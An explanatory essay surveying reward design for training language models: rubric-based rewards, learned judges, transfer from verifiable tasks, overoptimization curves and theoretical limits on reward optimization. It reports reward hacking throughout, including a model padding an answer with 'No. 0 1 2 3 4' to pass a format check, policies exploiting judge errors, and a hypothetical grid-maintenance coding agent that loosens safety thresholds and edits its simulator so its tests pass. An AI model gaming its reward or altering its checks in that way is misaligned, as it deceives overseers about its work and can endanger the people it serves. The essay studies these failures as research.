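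*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 as released models whose developers report using rubric-style criteria in training or in preparing data. GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-play include creativity, expressiveness and consistency over long dialogues. DeepSeek-V4 uses a generative reward model for tasks that are hard to verify. All four models come from Chinese companies. According to the survey, developers often document these practices only in part.

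Models trained with judged rewards can write competitively. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares V4-Pro with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on Chinese report writing, where V4-Pro won 350 of 527 contests and lost 162. On news reports the result was much closer, at 27 wins to 22. These results make it hard to argue that judged rewards ruin writing, but they don't separate the effect of those rewards from that of better data or a stronger base model.

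### Why the approach might scale

The most general reason for optimism is that judging is often easier than producing. DeepSeek gives the example of planning a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating any city, hotel, attraction or restaurant, where the limits on other spending depend on the price of the second night's hotel. Finding an itinerary that meets these requirements takes a long search, but checking one is straightforward. The company generated 4,417 such tasks for V3.2, each with a program to check the result. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) aims to exploit the same difference in difficulty in domains without a verifier. The objection is that the itinerary is easy to check because its requirements are explicit, whereas judging whether a research plan is promising may take as much expertise as writing one.

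Judges should also improve as language models do, since a developer can use each new model as the next judge. Better models should also write better rubrics. When Gunjal and colleagues withheld the reference answers, a policy trained with rubrics from GPT-4o scored 34.2% on HealthBench, against 31.9% with rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. But the policy improves as well, and a stronger policy may find errors in the judge or rubric that a weaker one could not.

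Third, people can inspect a rubric's criteria. A preference reward model outputs a number with no explanation, but a rubric gives a separate score for each criterion, so an engineer can see which criterion gave an answer undeserved points and rewrite that criterion. *Reward Engine* (2026) applies this idea by testing a reward against counterexamples before training begins, accepting a repair only if the reward still handles the earlier cases correctly, and then freezing the reward while it is in use.

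Inspecting rubrics is also practical, because their number depends on the number of questions, not the number of rollouts. Reading every answer in DeepSeek's long R1 run would take centuries, but one person could read all 20,000 rubrics in Scale AI's medical collection in about 670 hours, or a third of a working year, at two minutes each.

Some errors would be obvious to such a reader. Scale AI's chemistry questions include one about "immulcifiers", presumably a garbling of "emulsifiers", and its rubric awards 4 points for explaining how immulcifiers affect solubility. The reference answer was a single sentence stating that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene, so the model that wrote the rubric had to supply most of the other criteria. A chemist would notice the nonsense word, but might easily miss that the rubric had left out an important criterion.

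## The case that the limit lies elsewhere

Optimists and pessimists about judges both assume that a model gets better at open-ended work mainly by being rewarded for it. But it might learn much of the skill by training on mathematics and code. Developers might also recast open-ended tasks so that a program can check them. Even if neither works, training may run short of tasks, simulated workplaces or computing power before flaws in the reward matter much.

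### Skills that carry over from checkable tasks

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for transfer in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He put the chance of reaching "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. He was most confident about tasks with a check, and expected models to handle coding from start to finish within one or two years. His "one little bit of fundamental uncertainty" was about tasks without a check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel.

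Patel objected that emphasizing checking suggested a lack of faith in generalization, since people get good both at tasks that can be checked and at tasks that can't. Amodei replied that generalization was why he was almost sure: "We already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't." He worries that models might master everything that can be checked and carry many of those skills over to other tasks, but not completely.

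Amodei expects more transfer as training becomes more varied. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, learned from a narrow collection of fiction and generalized poorly, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to generalize. He thinks reinforcement learning is following the same path, from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks. He gave Patel no measurements, and he runs a company that sells these models, so his claim needs outside evidence.

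Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Where and What to Reward?* They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model without any chat training, and used 5,000 prompts per run. One policy practised competition mathematics and was graded against an answer key. Another answered chat prompts, was scored by a preference reward model, and never saw a reference answer. They also tested General-Reasoner, a model of the same size from another team. That team had trained it on 230,000 questions from many subjects, using a small model to compare final answers to a key.

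| Training | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | Arena-Hard (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answer key | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| General-Reasoner | 77.0 | 85.4 | 30.3 | 65.0 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics alone produced a little under half of the AlpacaEval gain that chat training did, and about 70% of the Arena-Hard gain. Language models judged both chat tests, so the chat-trained policy may have benefited from a reward model with preferences similar to the judges'. The mathematics-trained policy did not have this advantage, because its rewards came from an answer key.

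The variety that Amodei is counting on didn't help much here. General-Reasoner was trained on 46 times as many questions as the mathematics-trained policy, from a wider range of subjects, but scored about the same on chat. Its questions all had short reference answers, though, so they were much less varied than the mixture of tasks Amodei described. Chat training also transferred to mathematics. The chat-trained policy nearly matched the mathematics-trained one on MATH500, which suggests both kinds of training partly draw out abilities the base model already had.

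*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found transfer beyond mathematics in a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised the model's average on four tests of what they call non-reasoning tasks from 45.7 to 53.2. Imitating a stronger model's solutions to the same problems lowered the average to 29.0 or less. About 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning came from one test, in which the model answers conversational questions about a passage. The score for following instructions rose only from 69.2 to 70.0. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) likewise describes the gains outside mathematics as limited, although reinforcement learning damages other skills less than imitation does.

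Results are worse for models that have already had further training. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu et al., 2025) compared 18 models trained by reinforcement learning with their starting versions, which could already follow basic instructions. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the subjects each model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. Results varied widely between models. One coding model gained 30 points in its own field and lost 23 outside it, while a mathematics model gained 5.1 points in mathematics and 1.7 in other subjects.

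Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each, one copy on mathematics, one on code and one on subjects that depend on knowledge. Training on mathematics improved performance on code, and vice versa, but neither reliably improved performance in law, finance or medicine. This fits the idea that early reinforcement learning teaches a base model general habits, such as working through a question before answering it, which a model with more training already has. If so, the large chat gains in Yin and colleagues' experiments are weak evidence of how much transfer a company can expect on its latest model. However, the studies differ in more than their starting points, and models this small may also transfer less.

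The law, finance and medicine tests have answer keys too. None of these studies had professionals grade research or advice, so they leave Amodei's claim about the hardest uncheckable tasks largely untested. They support some transfer to ordinary chat, but give much less reason to expect that transfer to keep growing without any reward for open-ended work.

### Turning open-ended tasks into checkable ones

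A program can check whether a model picked the story that readers preferred, even though it can't judge whether a story is good. Zhang, Ding and colleagues used this idea to train models at the Chinese company Baidu in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025).

The team took about 20,000 prompts from existing preference datasets, each with one answer marked as better and one as worse. The policy sees the prompt and both answers in random order, reasons about them, and ends with the letter A or B. A program gives a reward of 1 if the letter matches the label and 0 otherwise. In one example, the prompt asks for a consultant on modern history, and both answers are about the attacks of 11 September 2001. One begins by referring to the claim that they were an inside job, and the other by describing them as terrorist attacks. The team left out questions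 that the policy already answered correctly more than 85% of the time, since it would learn little from them.

In early experiments, policies that practised only on these questions began to write very short responses. The team therefore mixed in some ordinary prompts, scored by a reward model:

objective = average score on the A-or-B questions + 0.1 × average reward-model score

The ordinary prompts were a 5% sample of the comparison policy's prompt set. That policy trained only against the reward model, with the same number of training samples and computing budget.

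| Starting model | Reward model only | Multiple choice plus a little reward model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.47 | 40.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28.99 | 31.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 37.92 | 38.42 |

These are averages over seven tests of chat, creative writing and instruction following. The first two models reason at length before answering, while the third, which gained only half a point, does not. The tests use different scales, and AlpacaEval alone accounts for almost half of the 3.29-point gain in the first row. When both methods used the same prompts, the gain was 1.75 points.

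To test whether the extra preference labels explained the improvement, Zhang and colleagues also trained a model directly on them, using a standard method that makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. That model scored only 33.77, so practice at comparing answers seems to have improved the original model's own writing, which is also a form of transfer.

The method has a real advantage over a judge. In the multiple-choice part of training, the program reads only a letter, so the policy can't earn anything by padding its answer or flattering the reader. But the conversion loses several things:

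- The check is only as good as the labels. If annotators preferred longer answers, the policy earns reward for learning that preference.
- The policy practises choosing between finished answers, so nothing in this part of training rewards it for writing one better than both.
- A guess earns full reward half the time, whatever reasoning comes before it.
- The small reward-model term is still needed, and the policy could still exploit it.

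Another approach needs only a reference answer. The policy reasons about a question, and its reward is the probability it then gives to the reference answer. Useful reasoning should make a good answer more likely. (By the definition used here this is still a learned reward, because a trained model supplies the number, but there is no separate judge.)

Long answers make plain probability useless. If a model gives each word of a 100-word answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003, and a slight improvement in the reasoning hardly changes it. *RLPR* (2025) proposes averaging the probabilities of the individual word pieces, because multiplying them makes the reward too sensitive to small changes such as synonyms. Taking the logarithm also solves the problem of tiny numbers:

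reward = log P(reference answer | question, reasoning)

In this example, the reward would be about −10.5, and it would rise noticeably if the reasoning made the answer more likely.

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared these rewards on two 3-billion-parameter models. For mathematics with short answers, the logarithmic version worked about as well as an answer key. On long proofs and general requests, plain probability failed, as expected, and the logarithmic reward did no better than ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate the reference answers. The logarithmic reward also made the models' reasoning almost disappear. On proofs, one model's reasoning fell from 474 tokens (roughly, words) to 9. Forcing the reasoning to stay long made performance worse.

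They point out that another group eventually beat ordinary fine-tuning with a related reward, after training about ten times longer. However, both groups measured how well the model predicted the reference text rather than the quality of the model's own answers. If an excellent essay takes a different approach from the reference, this measure gives it no credit for the difference.

The crudest conversion rewards only the parts of a request that a program can already check, so a poor answer can pass. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, asked DeepSeek V4 Pro a question and required the answer to include exactly five numbers. The model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed the check. Without the requirement, it had given an answer that three model judges rated 9.33 out of 10.

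Yoon and colleagues then trained five small model configurations on checks of this kind. The average share of requirements met rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's average rating of answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. The checker correctly measured whether answers met the requirements, but meeting them was a poor proxy for a good answer.

Their remedy measures how likely the untrained policy would be to write a response given the request alone, without the added requirements. A response earns a small bonus if this likelihood falls between those of two answers that the untrained policy wrote, one with the requirements and one without. If the likelihood is above that range, the response earns no bonus, because rewarding likelihood without a limit had taught policies to repeat phrases. Quality stayed at 4.59, but the share of requirements met reached only 34.64%, so protecting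 quality meant giving up more than half of the gain.

Conversion can therefore provide useful training, but someone still has to decide what good work is when labeling preferences, providing the reference answer or choosing the requirements. Conversion may be worthwhile anyway, since experts can inspect a fixed set of labels before training starts and the policy can't change them.

### Tasks, computing power and credit for single steps

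*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) challenges the idea that long tasks need a judge even where a program can check the result. A judge seems necessary because a single score at the end gives little information about each decision. The paper describes training on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps in which an agent writes and runs Python over dozens of turns. Unit tests then check the state of the apps, and the policy earned 1 if every test passed and 0 otherwise.

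The trained policy, a Qwen3-14B model, completed 86.9% of the tasks in AppWorld's Test-Normal set and 67.6% in the harder Test-Challenge set. It improved on its starting model by more than 50 points and topped the public leaderboard in February 2026, ahead of systems that used denser rewards or several cooperating agents.

Earlier attempts had found that the hardest tasks harmed training. The explanation offered for this is that the policy tried each task too few times. GRPO needs a mix of successes and failures to learn from. If each rollout succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of n is mixed is:

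P = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a policy solves a task 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 34% in a group of 8 rollouts and 81% in a group of 32. Most small groups therefore contain only failures and teach the policy nothing about the task, and a developer might wrongly conclude that the task needs rewards for individual steps. Larger groups reduce the problem but use more computing power.

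The supply of tasks was a second limit. An environment has a limited number of tasks with tests, so the policy has to repeat them, and its attempts can become more similar. A mild KL penalty and using only fresh rollouts in each update limited this. Environments are also a limit if each one takes skilled people months to build. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending $1 billion on them, which suggests that companies see a shortage. Amodei told Patel that the aim of building them is variety, as with pretraining data, rather than coverage of every skill a model will need.

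The result weakens one argument for learned rewards, that long tasks force developers to score half-finished work. It doesn't show that learned rewards are good enough for long tasks, because AppWorld has a verifier. Sampling more attempts may even backfire with a judge. If 5% of rollouts trigger a scoring error in their favor, a group of 32 has the same 81% chance of containing at least one such rollout. If it contains exactly one and the judge gives the others equal scores, that rollout gets an advantage of about +5.6. The extra attempts that help a policy find rare successes would therefore also help it find rare exploits.

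Yin and colleagues come closer to comparing the learned reward with other possible bottlenecks. With the same 8-billion-parameter reward model, increasing the chat prompts from 1,000 to 5,000, and the training steps with them, raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.8 to 61.2. Replacing a 3-billion-parameter reward model with the 8-billion-parameter one raised it by only 7.2 points and slightly lowered the Arena-Hard score. More training therefore helped far more than a larger reward model. But the longest run had just 60 steps, and all the reward models were trained on the same preference data, so the larger one may have made the same kinds of errors as the smaller one.

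Amodei's list of what drives progress begins with computing power, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, and the length of training. The next item is a training objective that can keep scaling, and he includes subjective rewards there as well as the objective ones that mathematics and code provide. The list doesn't settle whether learned rewards will become the bottleneck, because a subjective reward that stopped improving the policy after a few hundred steps would fail his condition, however much computing power was available.

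### What each argument predicts

If models improve at open-ended work mainly through transfer from checkable tasks, a company could stop improving its judges, keep adding checkable tasks, and still see steady gains when professionals grade the open-ended work. Neither side in the dispute over judges expects this, because both think progress on such work depends on a reward that pessimists expect to fail and optimists expect to keep improving. General-Reasoner's chat scores are evidence against transfer as the main route, at least for a small model and one kind of question.

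If converting writing tasks into A-or-B questions avoids the limits of a learned judge, policies trained on those questions should keep getting better at writing long after policies trained against a judge have learned to exploit it. Improving the labels should also help more than improving the judge. Pessimists expect policies to exploit the labels too, because labels are also a proxy. Optimists would expect a good rubric to work better than conversion, since it is used to grade the policy's own answer. Zhang and colleagues compared only finished models, after runs of about 12 hours each, so their results don't show how the methods compare as training gets longer.

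A shortage of tasks, environments or computing power would hold agents back even if the reward were perfect. If such a shortage is the limit, agents should struggle to improve on long tasks with a verifier about as much as on equally long tasks without one. Both views about judges imply instead that agents should improve faster on the tasks with a verifier for as long as judges are weaker than tests. AppWorld could supply the tasks with a verifier for this comparison. The tasks without one would need to be of similar length and use the same apps, but be jobs that unit tests can't adequately assess, such as planning a family holiday.

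## How far a learned reward can be optimized before real quality stops rising

Training a policy against a judge has to stop before overoptimization sets in, but stopping too early gives up improvement the judge could still provide. Researchers have tried to predict when to stop by fitting curves to experimental results and by proving limits.

### The overoptimization curve

Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters and proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and each proxy in the main comparison was trained on 90,000 of them. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy.

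They measured optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point. Under reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed this formula:

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain over the starting policy, in standard deviations of the gold score. The coefficient α sets how much quality each unit of d adds early on, and β sets how quickly that return shrinks. The peak is where the slope is zero:

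α − β ln d − β = 0, so d* = exp(α/β − 1)

Substituting d* into the formula gives a peak gain of βd*. The gain falls back to zero when d reaches e (about 2.7) times d*, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The values below assume α = 1 and are illustrations, not measurements.

| β | d at the peak | KL at the peak | Peak gain | KL at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
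| 1/2 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 55 |
| 2/5 | 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 | 148 |
| 1/3 | 7.4 | 55 | 2.46 | 403 |

Reducing β from 1/2 to 1/3 lets the policy reach 7.4 times the KL divergence before quality falls, and raises peak quality by 81%.

Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy size, while β fell by roughly the same amount each time the size doubled. A larger reward model therefore helps mainly by letting training continue for longer before real quality peaks. The trend can't continue forever, though. If β reached zero, the formula would have no peak, which would imply a reward model that can't be exploited. Experiments on proxies of up to 3 billion parameters don't support that conclusion.

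The two coefficients probably reflect different kinds of error. If the proxy is the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the real share of any gain in proxy reward is

variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise)

When the proxy's noise and the true reward have equal variances, half of every gain in proxy reward is a gain in real quality, however long training lasts. Such noise lowers α, but Gao and colleagues attribute most of β, and therefore the downturn in quality, to the policy moving away from the answers the proxy was trained on.

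Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started out better and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. This is some evidence against the view that stronger policies find a reward model's errors sooner, though it comes from only two sizes, both small by current standards. Gao and colleagues also warn that their formulas may not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy.

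A stopping point found for one optimization method doesn't apply to another. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the proxy reward model picks one, without any training of the policy. The gold reward then follows d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it held when they tested it for n up to 60,000. The KL divergence of best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is only about 10 at n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning needs a far larger KL divergence for the same improvement.

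Adding a KL penalty didn't raise the peak gold reward either. Policies trained with and without one had the same gold reward at the same KL divergence, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. Retraining the proxy k times at equal intervals should raise the final gold reward by βd ln k if α and β stay constant.

### Newer judges, and other curves

The same rise and fall appears with rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a policy trained on medical rubrics and evaluated on a different test, HealthBench-Hard. Its gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had declined by step 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. In the science version of the experiment, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

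Pretrained language models can produce the same curve when they act as judges. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports an experiment in creative writing. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes on pairs of stories, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of pairs it hadn't seen. Smaller judges learned from the gold judge's verdicts. A policy then wrote two stories for each prompt, and training raised the probability of the one a smaller judge preferred. When the policy was trained against one 4-billion-parameter judge, its Elo rating under the gold judge peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460.

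That judge had matched the gold verdict on 83.2% of a fixed set of story pairs. The same model without any training as a judge matched it on 60.0%, yet the policy trained against this untrained judge was at 542 by step 460, slightly ahead. The trained judge's extra accuracy did help, since it produced the higher peak, but accuracy on a fixed set didn't show how long the gains would last. Size helped here too, at least for judges that gave a verdict without written reasoning. The 4-billion-parameter policy wrote better, by the gold judge's standard, when it was trained against judges larger than itself than against judges of its own size.

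*Chasing the Tail* (2025) may explain why a proxy's average accuracy is a poor guide. It argues that the result of optimizing against a proxy depends on its accuracy among the best answers. A judge that reliably separates bad stories from decent ones is useful at first, but once the policy writes only decent stories, the judge has to rank them against each other.

Gold reward doesn't always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which selecting answers with an imperfect proxy can also produce steady improvement, an immediate decline, or a decline followed by improvement. The training algorithm can also cause a fall in gold reward. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), by Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports that earlier methods for training on a continuous stream of new preferences collapsed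 after a certain number of updates. Adding a small positive constant to every training signal prevented the collapse. It is therefore worth reading some of the answers before attributing a fall in gold reward to the learned reward.

A model, sometimes applying a rubric, supplied the gold score in all of these experiments except the Khalaf analysis, which is theoretical. Mistakes that this model shares with the proxy don't show up in the gold score, so real quality may peak earlier than the curves suggest.

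### A ceiling set by the amount of feedback

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, but they found no simple rule for how much. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, even large proxies did little better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a rule and prove it for a simplified model of the problem:

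gain in gold reward ≤ σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of gold reward across possible answers, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. K and the data each impose a limit, and the lower of the two applies.

Suppose 1% of answers are relevant to a prompt, so p = 0.01. The data limit is then 3.26σ with 10,000 comparisons and 4.45σ with a million, so a hundred times as much data raises the limit by only 37%. Doubling the original limit would take about 82 billion comparisons. Data is therefore a bottleneck in the sense that each further increase of the same size takes more comparisons than the last.

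The ceiling of 3.26σ above average isn't low. If quality follows a normal distribution, only about one answer in 1,800 reaches it. But σ measures the spread among the available answers, so if they are all mediocre, even one at the ceiling may be mediocre.

The proof treats training as choosing an answer from a large pool, where each answer has an independent, normally distributed gold reward. It derives the two limits separately.

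**The KL limit.** The starting policy chooses without knowing the rewards, so its gain averages zero, with standard deviation σ. A standard inequality from information theory restricts how far any other policy with KL divergence K can raise that average. For every positive number t,

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The amount of comparison data also limits the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and on average at most 2pM of those are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so choosing one gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those compared. The expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), by the same minimization with ln(1 + 2pM) in place of K. This bound grows slowly with M because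 the best of 20,000 draws is not much better than the best of 200.

The limits are equal when K = ln(1 + 2pM), which is 5.3 for 10,000 comparisons and 9.9 for a million. Moving the policy further can't raise the upper limit on quality. The theorem gives only this limit and doesn't predict how far quality would fall.

Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can get within a constant factor of this ceiling if annotators compare every pair in a group of about √(2M) answers, which reveals the answers' full ranking. The guarantee requires p√(2M) to be at least 4. With 10,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the product is only 1.4, so the guarantee doesn't apply and a developer might never get near the 3.26σ ceiling.

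### Testing the ceiling

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. A 4-billion-parameter policy wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model compared them in pairs. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, each proxy then picked the answer it scored highest from up to 8,192 candidates. The researchers varied the number of candidates and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy's picks reached.

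They fitted the peaks to four possible rules, each with two adjustable constants. R² is the share of the variation that a rule accounts for, here for the smallest proxy with error-free labels:

| Peak gold reward grows with | R² |
|---|---|
| √(ln M) | 0.992 |
| ln M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they barely distinguish √(ln M) from ln M. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the error-free ones, ln M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better, while √(ln M) fitted the two larger proxies slightly but consistently better. Either rule means steeply diminishing returns, and each fit uses only ten trained proxies.

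In the experiment, the researchers used the proxy to select from answers that the starting policy had already written, or reweighted those answers to imitate ideal training with a KL penalty. They didn't train a policy, so an answer that the starting policy would write once in a billion attempts was very unlikely to appear. The "dhdhdhdh" solutions that Karpathy described are presumably of this kind, so the experiment probably understates how badly reinforcement learning can exploit the same proxies.

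### Where the assumptions fail

The proof assumes that the quality of one answer reveals nothing about the quality of another. Reward models are useful because this is false, and the experiment relies on that too, since its proxies scored new answers to new prompts. In the strict model, a proxy's score for an answer outside its comparisons would carry no information about that answer's quality, so choosing the answer for its score would bring no gain.

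Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough measure of how well comparisons generalize from one prompt to another. On that reading, a tenfold improvement in generalization raises the ceiling no more than ten times as many comparisons would. But a reward model might learn a general rule, such as "check that the source supports the claim", that applies to almost every answer. A few thousand comparisons could then raise the ceiling far more than the formula allows. The proof therefore doesn't explain why the curve fits well.

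Gold rewards weren't normally distributed either. For four test prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the scores had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones, especially for a creative-writing prompt. If that skew is typical of writing, exceptionally good answers are rarer than the formula assumes and the achievable gain is smaller.

A second assumption, that annotators choose the comparisons in advance, need not hold, because a developer can collect comparisons during training and choose the ones likely to be most informative. Asghari and colleagues had a 9-billion-parameter policy write 16 answers to each prompt. They attached 100 small networks to the reward model and requested a label for the pair of answers on which these networks disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched standard training on a fixed dataset with 200,000 labels.

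That is a large saving, but it improves quality less than it might seem. With p = 0.01, going from 20,000 comparisons to 200,000 raises the theoretical ceiling by 18%, from 3.46σ to 4.07σ. Asghari and colleagues project that the advantage will grow, so that a million well-chosen labels match a billion ordinary ones. If so, choosing comparisons during training would change the law itself by making returns diminish more slowly. But the projection goes well beyond their data, and a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, rather than people, supplied both the labels and the final evaluation.

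The formula assumes that the reward comes only from comparisons, which is the assumption that matters most for judges. With no comparisons, M = 0 and the formula allows no gain. But a judge has already been pretrained on medical textbooks, reviews and arguments about good writing, and a developer can also give it a rubric or a reference answer. The untrained judge that Raychev and colleagues tested matched 60% of the gold verdicts without being given any of them, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

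The data limit therefore applies best to preference reward models like the one DeepSeek trained on 66,000 comparisons. For a pretrained judge, only the KL limit still applies, because that part of the proof doesn't depend on where the policy's information comes from. The KL limit would apply even to a perfect judge with the same distribution of rewards, so developers can't use it to predict how far a flawed judge will improve the policy. They still have to measure how real quality changes as the policy is optimized.

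### Fixed objectives and very capable agents

An agent that acts in the world can do more damage with a flawed reward than a model that only writes answers. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. The agent is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. These changes increase its reward but also make a catastrophic blackout more likely.

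Their main theorem gives the least information about the designer's true preferences that a reward must contain to avoid catastrophe:

information ≥ (1/a) × D(v, b)

Here a is the greatest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The lowest acceptable value is v, and b is roughly the value of perfectly optimizing a reward unrelated to what the designer wants. D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities v and b.

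For example, if v = 0.5 and b = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If a is one in a million, the reward then needs at least 2.3 million bits. A choice between two options conveys at most one bit, so a designer relying only on comparisons would need at least 2.3 million of them. Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is far larger. They suggest that for a coding agent, specifying one acceptable outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes.

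The factor 1/a appears because the designer has to fix the reward before anyone knows which outcomes the agent can reach. Any one acceptable outcome may turn out to be unreachable, so the reward has to cover enough acceptable outcomes that the agent can reach at least one.

The theorem holds under strong conditions:

- The reward depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent achieved it.
- The designer fixes the reward in advance and never revises it.
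- The agent knows its environment and finds the policy that maximizes the reward.
- The true value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, or about which outcomes are reachable.

The theorem counts performance as catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between two levels. The higher level is that of an untrained agent acting at random, which achieves little but does little harm. The lower is that of a superintelligent agent pursuing an arbitrary goal, which could rearrange the world into something of almost no value to people. A follow-up paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), replaces the random agent with what would happen if nobody deployed an agent. It measures how much of the benefit of past human activity a deployed agent undoes. By this standard, a robot that breaks a vase does harm, but far too little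 to count as a catastrophe.

The condition about unrelated outcomes is the easiest to challenge, for the same reason as in the work on comparisons. Marklund and colleagues relax it by sorting outcomes into categories whose members all have the same value. They argue that this barely reduces the information required, because similar outcomes tend to be reachable in the same circumstances. That seems doubtful for broad categories. An agent could nearly always reach some outcome in which the grid keeps running and its safety thresholds stay unchanged. If a is close to 1 for such a category, the requirement in the example drops from 2.3 million bits to 2.3 bits. A pretrained judge also starts with a lot of information about what people value, although the theorem counts only the part that the reward reflects.

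Marklund and colleagues limit optimization with a KL penalty that keeps the agent close to the harmless starting policies. They prove that, however little information the designer can provide, some combination of reward and optimization strength will do better on average than the starting level. The proof needs the mild condition that starting policies which look equally good beforehand sometimes turn out differently. This result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", has the same shape as the curves that Gao and colleagues measured.

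A developer can't use the law to decide which reward to use or when to stop optimizing it, and the guaranteed improvement could be tiny. Limiting optimization also limits what the agent can achieve. Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest that the designer keep updating the reward as the agent works, which would remove the condition that the reward is fixed.

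## Whether judges that reason before scoring prevent gaming

A judge that must reply in one word has little chance to redo a calculation. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on school mathematics problems against judges that answered only yes or no. After a series of correct steps, one policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41, and a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer. A judge that wrote out the sum would probably have found the mistake.

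This is the intuitive argument for judges that reason before they score. DeepSeek built one in 2025 but did not settle whether a policy could still game it during training.

### An experiment with both kinds of judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), at Meta and Yale, tested directly whether judges that reason before scoring prevent gaming, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. (This is a different Liu from the one who led DeepSeek-GRM.) Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model whose reasoning anyone can read. It scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9, and the team trained smaller Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce those scores.

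The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning along with its scores. They then went through reinforcement learning with this reward:

reward = 1 − (judge's score − gold score)² / 81

A judge earns 0.89 if it is 3 points off and nothing if it is 9 points off. In practice, this second stage mostly taught the judges to finish their assessments in the right format.

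Three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters were then trained on general requests for up to 1,200 steps, with one of these judges supplying the reward. The judge was instructed to look for answers written to win a high score. The gold judge was not used to train the policies, but it scored their answers to 1,000 held-out requests during training.

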